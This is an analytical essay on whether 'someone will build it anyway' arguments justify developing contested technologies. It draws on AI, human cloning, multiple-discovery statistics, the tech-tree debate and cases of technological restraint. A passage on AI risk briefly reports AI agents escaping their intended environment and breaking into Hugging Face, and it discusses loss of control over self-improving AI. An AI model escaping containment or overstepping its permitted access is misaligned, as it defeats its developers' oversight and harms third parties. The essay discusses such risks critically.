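# Whether technological inevitability arguments justify developing a contested technology

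## What does the inevitability argument claim?

The inevitability argument is that someone will build a technology whatever we do, so we may, or should, build it. People usually make this argument about a contested technology, one whose development informed people oppose on moral grounds or because of its risks. The argument is closely related to technological determinism, the view that human choices hardly alter how technology develops, or that technology largely shapes society, or both. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits (*Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, 2024) describes the current version as a belief that nobody can stop an innovation once work on it has begun, and finds the same reasoning in older talk about the printing press and the car.

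The best-known recent examples come from artificial intelligence (AI). On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed the entrepreneur Elon Musk to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation". Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made the exchange public, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full. The two men co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, later in 2015.

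Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, gave a shorter version of the argument when he left Google in May 2023. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he told the New York Times he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". The word "excuse" suggests that he did not find the argument very convincing.

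US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the geopolitical version of the argument on 8 September 2026. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

The argument is older than the AI race. Perhaps its fullest short statement comes from Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist who wanted to help infertile couples by cloning. The procedure involves removing the DNA from an egg, fusing the egg with a cell from the person to be copied, and implanting the embryo in a womb. In May 2002, while Congress was considering a ban, Zavos told a House subcommittee that scientists would clone humans whether or not Congress forbade it, and that a ban would only help America's enemies. He urged Congress, "Let's do it here.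 Let's do it right" (Zavos, 2002, *Ethics and Cloning*). Cloning is a useful test case for the argument because, more than two decades later, there is still no confirmed human clone.

### What the AI companies are trying to build

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training, an automated process that adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well on very large amounts of data. Programmers do not write its behaviour rule by rule. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time; in late 2026 the leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Their stated or implied goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, and Hagy (2023) describes it as AI that is smarter than humans. That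 article is about Musk and Altman, who agreed that AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build it.

Such warnings rest on two separate worries, and Hinton voiced both in the 2023 remarks that Prakash reported. He did not see how to keep bad actors from using AI for bad things, and he thought that companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. Connor Martin, a fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, links the fear of losing control to self-improving AI, meaning models that build their own successors without needing human adjustments. Once models are more capable than the people who design them, he argues, those people have "by definition" lost the ability to impose their will. "By definition" is too strong, since a company's board can direct engineers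 who know far more than it does. The worry remains, however, because nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system will keep doing what its developers intend, a problem that researchers call alignment. The system could do harm without malice, and in the newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely compares humanity's position to that of an anthill on the site of a planned dam.

Some of the people building AI also talk this way. Musk told a jury in April 2026 that AI "could kill us all", Fortune (2026) reported. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, a personal judgement not based on measurement. His estimate followed an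 incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused part of its frontier development in response.

Lovely thinks the most common reason given for continuing to build AGI is that it is inevitable, because it is too useful not to build and because someone less responsible will build it otherwise. Martin sees "a collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that whatever people can invent, somebody will. Altman said in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." Eisikovits points out that AI companies make their money from adoption, so they gain when the public sees AI as inevitable. That is a good reason to check the claim closely, but it does not make the claim false, and Hinton had just given up his job at an AI company when he made his remark.

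### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Capable people are pursuing the technology, so it is feasible and worthwhile.
2. Someone will therefore build it.
3. Our abstaining would change nothing.
4. It is better that we build it than that others do.
5. So we may, or should, build it.

Hardly anyone states all five. Hinton claimed only that his abstaining would have changed nothing, and he used that thought to console himself rather than to decide what to do. In his email, Altman predicted that AI will happen, then stated a preference about who should get there first. Bessent took the Chinese effort as given and spoke about the disadvantages of coming second. Zavos comes closest to stating the whole sequence.

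The steps are also different kinds of claims. The claim that someone will build a technology is a prediction, and the history of invention is relevant to it. The claim that one actor's abstaining would change nothing is about what would happen if that actor behaved differently, which nobody observes directly. The claim that one builder is better than another compares outcomes, and the conclusion is a moral judgement. People can easily assume that evidence for the prediction also supports the later steps, but showing convincingly that AGI is coming does not by itself give any company a reason to build it.

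Steps 3 and 4 are consistent only if step 3 is narrower than it sounds. If abstaining changed nothing, it would not matter who builds the technology, and we would have no reason to prefer ourselves to a rival. Step 3 must therefore mean that our abstaining would not change *whether* the technology arrives, though it may change who makes it and how. Altman's email fits this reading, since he treated the arrival of AI as settled and Google's lead as something he could affect. But anyone who adopts this reading has admitted that the builder's choices make a difference, and must then ask what else those choices affect, including when the technology arrives.

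There is a further gap between "may" and "should" in the conclusion. If abstaining changes nothing, then developing the technology does no added harm, which shows at most that it is permissible. To show that we have a good reason to develop it, or even a duty, a speaker must also claim that we would do it better than others would.

### How each step can fail on its own

Human cloning shows that people's eagerness to develop a technology can be poor evidence that it is feasible, let alone worthwhile. After the 1997 announcement of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, several people said they would clone a human. *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) lists them: the physicist Richard Seed, who seems to have done nothing; Zavos and his colleague Severino Antinori, who claimed pregnancies but never announced a birth; and Clonaid, a company set up by a religious group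 that believes in aliens, which claimed 14 cloned children and let nobody test them. At a House hearing summarised by the Women's Congressional Policy Institute, a biotechnology industry representative said that fewer than 3 to 5 percent of attempts to clone animals succeeded. Zavos blamed the failures on "other people's incompetence". The prediction did come true for embryos, but by another route. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon, which wanted stem cells and not babies, cloned human embryos.

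The prediction can fail even where the technology looks feasible. Mitalipov's result and the birth of two cloned monkeys in China, announced in 2018, removed much of the doubt about the basic technique. Many countries had no ban, and the customers people usually imagine for cloning, grieving parents and vain billionaires, still existed. Yet Greely knew of no one who had tried to clone a baby, or had even announced a plan to since those results, and he called this "a real mystery". He later gave some partial answers in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*: there is no good reason to do it, the ethical objections are severe, and the subject has lost its glamour.

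A defender of Zavos could fairly reply that human cloning may still not be feasible in practice. The Chinese team needed about 80 cloned embryos for its two live births. A later experiment with rhesus monkeys produced one surviving animal from 113 embryos, a rate so low that an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought it ruled out human cloning. If so, the mistake was to claim that cloning was feasible, not to infer that a feasible technology will arrive. The record does not show which was the mistake, and probably both played a part. Either way, any single clinic's decision to abstain may still have changed nothing. A doctor who turned down the work in 2002 did not affect the number of clones, because everyone who tried failed.

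Even if cloned children are inevitable, abstaining might still change a good deal. Zavos told Congress that a ban would not stop cloning, yet he also objected that it would make cloning more expensive and force couples to travel abroad. He added that, a generation earlier, critics of in vitro fertilisation might have delayed its introduction. When something costs more and is further away, fewer people usually get it, and they get it later.

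The claim that it is better for us to build depends on who "we" are. Zavos promised not to proceed until the risks were comparable with those of other fertility treatments. If he was overconfident, his clinic would have been no safer than its rivals, however certain the arrival of cloning and however useless his abstaining. Altman gave two grounds for preferring his project to Google's: a nonprofit would own the technology, and the project would support regulation. Both were promises about the future conduct of an organisation that did not yet exist. (Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has since defended a version of this step at much greater length.)

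Finally, someone can accept all four premises and reject the conclusion. For example, a doctor might believe that a careless clinic will clone a child next year if she refuses, and that her own clinic would do it more safely. She might still think it wrong to expose a child to the risks, because cloned mammals have died or developed abnormally at very high rates. Whether she is right is a moral question that can't be settled by forecasting.

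### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Much of the argument's force comes from the word "inevitable," which can mean at least four things. A speaker who calls human cloning inevitable might mean that it will exist some day, that it will exist by a certain date, that it will take a certain form, or that a certain actor cannot prevent it.

The safest of these claims is that a technology will exist *some day*, because no amount of waiting can refute it. Scientific American's *Cloning of a Human* could report that nobody had made a human clone and still call the process seemingly inevitable, without contradiction. This claim is also the least useful, because a parliament or company deciding what to do this year learns very little from a prediction with no deadline.

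Predictions of when a technology will arrive can be wrong, as they were with cloning. Zavos told legislators that he expected a cloned child "sometime next year", according to Progress Educational Trust's *More clone claims*. AI forecasts have tended to put the date too late. Hinton said in 2023 that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and had cut this to 20 years or less. By September 2026, industry leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. Neither record supports much confidence in a timetable, even from people who are right that the technology will arrive. The timetable matters a great deal if the danger is that a technology will be built before anyone knows how to control it.

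A technology's form is often less settled than its arrival. Cloning did arrive, as a service for pet owners and livestock breeders and a source of polo ponies. But its most promising medical use, making stem cells matched to a patient, went largely to a rival method that reprograms ordinary skin cells and needs neither eggs nor embryos. In 2026, Futurism relayed a report that the founders of the startup R3 Bio privately hoped to grow "brainless clones" as replacement bodies. The company called this "categorically false" in a statement that Silicon Canals reprinted. Such clones, if they ever existed, would hardly be what Zavos had promised infertile couples. In his email, Altman likewise treated AI's arrival as fixed but its form as open, since a nonprofit might own it. The AI startup Mechanize goes further, arguing in an essay that people have little say over the form either.

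The claim that *a certain actor* cannot prevent a technology is the easiest to establish, and also the easiest to stretch into a broader claim. Congress could not have stopped Zavos from working abroad, and he told its members that he had no intention of cloning anyone in the United States whether or not they passed a law. This does not show that governments acting together could not have stopped him, or that he would have succeeded if they had done nothing. In 2005 the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against human cloning, on a divided vote, and still no human clones appeared.

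Bessent's statement is a claim about an actor too. Taken literally, "we can't pause" is false. Talk Radio 1190's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026) reports that a week later he told Congress that AI companies could "stop any time they want to". The two remarks are compatible if "can't" means that pausing would do the United States too much harm. On that reading, he was not describing anything inevitable. The harm depends on what China does, and if China were willing to pause, his stated reason for not pausing would disappear. By November he was describing a US-Chinese dialogue on the risks of superintelligence. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue included no commitment by either side to slow down.

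## Would the same technologies arrive whoever worked on them?

The best historical evidence for inevitability is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently invent or discover the same thing at about the same time. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each went to the US Patent Office with a design for the telephone. Without Bell, the world would still have got telephones, probably within a few years. People who generalise from such cases conclude that individual inventors hardly matter, because somebody will make each invention once the necessary knowledge exists.

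In their 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. One was the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented on their own. The technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes their comment in *What Technology Wants* (2010): "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

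In 1961 another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further and argued that several people independently making the same discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), he had found 261 examples of multiple discovery and noticed that people had been independently rediscovering the phenomenon itself since at least the early 19th century. He reasoned that scientists usually drop a problem when they hear that a rival has solved it, so a discovery that three groups were about to make is recorded as the work of one. Kelly gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who abandoned a set of questions after seeing that several other authors were following the same line.

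Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the right knowledge and tools have accumulated and a good number of investigators are also paying attention to the problem. This last condition matters here because researchers' attention depends partly on what their societies fund, reward and allow.

### How common are multiple discoveries?

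A list of multiples (discoveries that more than one person made independently) leaves out what only one person discovered and what nobody discovered, so it can't show how common multiples are. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, looks for studies that measure how often duplicates occur in a whole population of ideas. In a 1966 survey, 63% of academics said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2% said that this had already happened to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% per project if they were halfway through on average. At that risk, someone who has done 40 projects has about a 64% chance of having been beaten at least once, so the two survey figures are compatible. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, more than one team had independently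 worked on 2.9% of proteins.

The rate is far lower for patents. Until 2013, the US Patent Office gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so it held a special proceeding when two applicants seemed to have the same invention. It decided 1,329 such proceedings between 1998 and 2014. Over a similar period, inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications, so at most about 0.02% of them had a rival of this kind.

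Clancy then estimates how long an idea would go unpublished if the person working on it gave up. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. This suggests that for most papers and patents, nobody else would soon produce the same work. But important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular cluster of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. If an important idea has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main advances in science and technology don't depend on particular people but the smaller ones do, and that the most dependent are discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

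This distinction helps the inevitability argument for AI. People have clearly noticed AGI's importance, so the low average rates for papers and patents are weak evidence about it.

The lists also count loosely similar things as the same. Simonton (2018), in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, points out that Newton's calculus was so cumbersome that it held back English mathematics for more than a century, while students today learn Leibniz's version. Historians group several steam turbines together as one multiple although their designs have little in common. Some of the inventors were not independent either. The man who patented the achromatic lens in 1758 had learned that someone else had already made one. Many "simultaneous" discoveries also happened years apart. In one study, only a fifth of multiples fell within a single year, and more than a third took a decade or longer.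 Gregor Mendel, for example, worked out the laws of inheritance in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900.

The best test would be to separate several groups of capable people and see whether they come up with the same things. Secrecy during the Second World War separated nuclear physicists in roughly this way. Kelly describes how six teams, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States, each derived the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a chain reaction. This is impressive evidence that the formula didn't depend on any one team. However, the teams wrote it differently and made different assumptions, and four of them treated it as mere theory. The other two used it in their experiments, and one of them went on to build the bomb.

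The longer scientists are separated, the more their work diverges. Clancy recounts that during the First World War, citations to enemy scientists fell by 85%, and the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. After the Cold War he took it to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Two decades would be a long time in a debate about whether to build something now, even though it is short in the history of mathematics.

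### Simonton's chance model

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used lists of multiples to argue that chance explains them better than inevitability does. Suppose 100 people are looking for a discovery, and each has a 1% chance of making it before news of a success gets out. On average one person will succeed, but sometimes two or three will, and sometimes nobody will. When many people each have a small, independent chance, the number of successes closely follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* successes is then *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!, where *m* is the average number of successes, e is about 2.718, and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*.

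Out of 1,000 possible discoveries, the formula gives the following numbers.

| People who make the discovery | If the average is 1 | If the average is 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 368 | 50 |
| 1 | 368 | 149 |
| 2 (a doublet) | 184 | 224 |
| 3 (a triplet) | 61 | 224 |
| 4 | 15 | 168 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 185 |

With an average of one success, the model produces 264 multiples, almost exactly as many as Merton found. Yet none of the 1,000 potential discoveries was certain, and 368 of them were never made. A long list of multiples is therefore what we would expect if a great deal depended on luck.

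The real lists look more like the left-hand column. Simonton reports that doublets far outnumber all larger multiples combined, whereas he would expect large multiples to dominate if discoveries were inevitable. Under the formula, doublets outnumber all larger multiples only if the average is below about 1.8, in which case at least a sixth of possible discoveries go unmade. Simonton adds that discoveries made once outnumber all the multiples. This requires an average below about 1.26, which leaves more than a quarter unmade.

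Simonton reached similar conclusions with better data in his own papers. In 1978, according to the summaries in his *Abstracts 1-199*, he found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. He inferred that many possible discoveries must be "total failures" and that technical progress is largely indeterminate. The following year he analysed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found the most support for chance as an explanation, followed by the idea that discoveries are products of their time.

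Kelly treats the same Poisson pattern as evidence for inevitability because it suggests that who finds what is random and that inventors are interchangeable. Inventors are interchangeable, at least within the model, but they can still all fail, so their interchangeability doesn't show that an invention is inevitable.

I do not think the model can carry all the weight that Simonton puts on it, however.

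Rivals stop when they hear of a success, so large multiples would be rare even if every discovery were certain to happen. Simonton notes that faster communication also makes them less common. His model gives every discovery the same chance, which the protein data contradict. A discovery that nobody makes in one round of attempts may still come in the next. Even if an idea has only a 3% chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after a century is below 5%, provided that people keep trying at the same rate. Simonton does establish that multiples do not prove inevitability. But he overreaches in the other direction in 2018, when he claims that physics would look very different today if Newton or Einstein had died in the cradle. In his 1978 paper, he had found the "great genius" theory no more tenable than the theory that society determines everything.

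### Why technologies might converge in the long run

Even if individual discoveries depend on luck, some forces could still push whole societies towards the same technologies. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed one. He notes that critics mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss a view, and he prefers to treat it as a family of claims that can be true at one scale and false at another. Someone who studies a single laboratory for five years will see engineers arguing, funders changing their minds and designs that could easily have turned out otherwise. A pattern that none of those people chose may still appear across a continent over five centuries.

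Dafoe explains the larger pattern with military-economic adaptationism. Societies may make different choices about technology, but they compete in war and trade. Those that adopt powerful technologies tend to defeat or outproduce the others, which must then copy them or decline. Over time, competition leaves fewer paths open, even if most people would have preferred a different one. Dafoe presents this as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which also allows for the constructivist view that social interests and values decide which technologies succeed.

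The mechanism is plausible, but it works only when several rivals are in serious competition and the technology gives an advantage soon enough to affect who wins. It also explains the spread of technologies better than their invention, since competition can only select from what somebody has already made.

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that in the very long run humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease" (the technological completion conjecture). He reasons that neglected capabilities become easier to reach as general knowledge and instruments improve, until a tiny effort is enough or someone gets there by an indirect route. The switch from cloning to reprogrammed skin cells as a source of stem cells is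 a small example of such a route.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even as research continues in other areas. This second possibility is permanent restraint, so it would be circular to use the conjecture to show that permanent restraint is impossible. The conjecture also has no timetable, and Bostrom thinks its results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions that surround them. He also allows that the Industrial Revolution might not have happened if history had run again.

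### Is the "tech tree" discovered or forged?

Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, defends a much stronger position in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). It argues that our present choices have little effect on which technologies we end up with, the order in which they arrive, or how people develop them. It compares civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can only delay. It uses the term "tech tree" to describe how each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could invent the telescope before people learned to grind lenses, or electric lighting before they learned to generate electricity. Since nobody designed these dependencies, it says, we discover the tree rather than create it.

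They offer two kinds of evidence. One is that inventions tend to follow quickly once they become possible, often in several places. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937.

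Their other evidence is that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and they compare this to evolution, which produced similar camera-like eyes in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus. Their historical example is the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had been separate for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Yet both had irrigated agriculture, cities on a grid, currency, the concept of zero, tax-collecting bureaucracies and professional armies.

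This is a serious argument, and the Aztec comparison is better evidence than another list of patents would be, because the two societies were independent. But the Aztecs and the Spanish had only very general features in common, such as cities and bureaucracies, and these may be inevitable even if no particular machine is. The aluminium and jet-engine inventors arrived at similar designs at nearly the same time, but they shared a scientific literature and lived in industrial economies with similar needs. GPT-4 is a single example, and the delay between a technology becoming possible and being invented is easy to measure only for technologies that somebody invented.

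Luke Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, replies to Mechanize's view in *Technocalvinism*, a title that compares it to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. He accepts that most technologies depend on earlier ones, but argues, with examples of varying quality, that societies with similar knowledge still choose what to pursue.

The best counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the things that separate civilisations invented. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, although the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push handcarts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The missing animals probably explain some of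 this, since a cart is less useful without them. Even so, the example seriously weakens the claim that societies develop the same technologies in the same way, because it shows that a society can have the idea, the roads and the need for a technology and still go without it for centuries.

Roman concrete is a less convincing example. Drago says that the recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years and that we have only just learned how to recreate it. Societies can therefore lose technologies, but builders found other ways to make strong concrete in the meantime, so the capability came back even though the recipe did not, as we would expect from Bostrom's conjecture. Drago also mentions the ancient Greek device for tracking the heavens, which supports his case better. The Greeks built it in the second century BC, and nobody made comparably complex machines again until at least the 14th century.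 A delay of some 1,500 years is compatible with a technology arriving eventually, but it shows that inventions don't always follow quickly once they are possible.

Renewable energy is the example most relevant to present choices. Barnett and colleagues say that societies can restrict nuclear power because they have good substitutes, but cannot forgo a technology with overwhelming advantages. Drago replies that the substitutes had to be developed. Governments and investors who were worried about the climate paid for solar and wind power for years while it was more expensive than coal, and their spending made it competitive. He exaggerates when he says that renewables now produce close to half of all electricity, since the world figure was about a third in 2024. A determinist can argue that solar panels would have become cheap eventually, but Drago's point still holds because the subsidies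 changed which energy sources became cheap first, and when.

Drago makes a similar claim about AI. Google published the transformer, the design behind current language models, when it could have kept the design secret, and donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. His estimate of decades is a guess, and other companies might well have made the same choices a little later. Still, Barnett and colleagues seem to accept that the timing can change. They say the remaining choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

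### Changing the order

A tech tree also leaves more freedom than the inevitability argument implies. It requires each invention to come after the things it depends on, but it does not fix the order of inventions that do not depend on each other. Suppose one line of research leads to a weapon and a separate line leads to a defence against it, each with five steps that must happen in sequence. The tree allows 252 ways to interleave those steps, and either the weapon or the defence could come first.

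In 2002, Bostrom proposed using this freedom to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. For example, he wanted governments to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying the development of biological weapons. The original passage, quoted in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024), accepts much of the inevitability argument, including that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bostrom concluded that we should try to influence the rate and sequence of development rather than build everything. Someone who accepts his prediction can therefore still choose what to work on.

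The physicist Michael Nielsen, who wrote those notes, thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans. A lock will not stop a determined burglar, he says, but it is still worth having. He also doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies belong on which side. A missile shield looks defensive but might encourage the country that has one to strike first. In 2002 Bostrom himself put superintelligence among the technologies to promote, partly because it could help protect us from dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now agree. His objection is a good reason for caution about particular choices, but it does not show that the order is fixed, since if anything he assumes that we can change the order and might do so badly.

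### Which kind of inevitability does this support?

The evidence best supports the claim that a technology will exist *some day*, as long as it is a broad capability, many people can see its value, and research continues. AGI fits that description well. The evidence that a technology will arrive *by a certain date* is much weaker. One inventor's absence from a crowded field may delay a technology by only months or years, but how many people work in the field depends on money and attention, which can change. The evidence is mostly against the claim that a technology's *form* is inevitable, because even the physicists who derived the same formula in wartime did different things with it.

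Bell could not have prevented the telephone by choosing not to work on it, and a single AI researcher who resigns today is probably in the same position. This does not show that governments, or all the companies in a field acting together, would be equally powerless. Most of the inventors on Ogburn and Thomas's list were free to go ahead, and many hoped for a patent or a reputation, so their successes provide very little evidence about what happens when laws, norms or agreements discourage everyone at once.

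## Have valuable technologies been held back?

To find out whether people can stop a technology, we need cases of restraint, in which someone had an incentive to pursue a technology but a choice, norm, law or agreement held it back. These cases are harder to find than inventions because a technology that nobody builds leaves few traces.

Restraint may be more ordinary than it sounds. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world "barely pursues any technologies", since most possible machines are worthless and nobody makes them. She thinks some kinds of AI may be just as worthless to build. If a superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, including its makers, they have no more reason to build it than to build a useless machine, and would do so only by mistake. Her point is true but not very reassuring, because AI companies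 disagree about the risk and plainly want to build AGI.

Grace's list of valuable technologies is better evidence. She says American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide, from the 1970s until the 2000s. Some technologies stall even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. However, much of her evidence is about delay. Penicillin did become a drug, and two other items on her list, fracking and genetically modified food, are big industries in some countries.

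Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, collected a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

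Some of the cases on Maas's list had causes other than restraint. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it, and bureaucratic infighting delayed some weapons. Maas acknowledges that it is often hard to tell why people gave up a project, and that moral concern, treaties or public pressure seem to have been the real reason in only "a few cases". But he also suspects that we undercount restraint, because the dangerous weapons people built are much better known than the ones they didn't, and because people looking back tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

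### Geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials

Jeffrey Heninger studied three cases in more detail for AI Impacts. He looked for situations in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall mainly on others.

One example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale. The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Heninger thinks the risks, which include changes in rainfall and damage to the ozone layer, are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Many climate scientists disagree, and their opposition is a large part of why geoengineering has been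 held back.

Until 2006, scientists avoided publishing on solar geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Experiments remained difficult because most climate scientists still opposed the idea, which kept funding scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against individual projects. Researchers tried twice after 2010 to carry out an outdoor stratospheric experiment, but neither went ahead. Governments seem unwilling to use a method that nobody has tested outdoors, so stopping the experiments has also kept the method from being used.

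This restraint has since weakened. In 2022 the startup Make Sunsets began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide, and Mexico, where it had launched some of them, announced a ban. Harvard researchers gave up their long-planned experiment in 2024, but the following year a British government agency funded small outdoor tests, and a company called Stardust raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particle. Stardust says it would deploy the particle only at the request of governments. No country is yet using aerosols to cool the planet.

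Restraint on nuclear power varies by country. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed all its plants by 1990, after the Chernobyl disaster and a referendum, and 94% of voters rejected a revival in 2011. Germany decided to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident and shut its last reactors in April 2023. The United States never banned new plants, but its regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. According to the nuclear case study in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

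Heninger estimates what the United States loses because of this. The country uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Suppose a fifth of that, 800 terawatt-hours, came from nuclear power instead of coal, and different regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper. The country would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.

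These figures are probably too high. The $20 is a guess about reactors that Americans have not built, and the financial saving almost disappears if nuclear power replaces natural gas instead of coal. The German estimate is firmer because Germany did close its plants. Closing half of them cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, against benefits of $0.2 billion, and caused about 1,100 deaths a year. Here too the restraint is weakening. In 2025, Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law and Italy's government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back.

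The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. This takes about two months, whereas an ordinary trial has to wait for some of its thousands of volunteers to catch the disease naturally. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an advocacy group found 38,000 people willing to take part in challenge trials, yet the first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) attributes the general caution to the ethics committees that review medical research. A committee gets the blame if it approves a study that harms someone, but little credit if it approves one that saves lives.

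Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have produced a COVID-19 vaccine two months earlier, saving trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of lives or more. A study cited in Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* put the gain at one to eight months. But Heninger also says that preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months, because researchers must produce the virus to medical standards and find a suitable dose. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, the month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Researchers could have saved time only by preparing faster or by accepting more risk to volunteers. This makes challenge trials the weakest of the three cases. The restraint also applied to only one way of testing vaccines, and the vaccines still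 arrived in record time.

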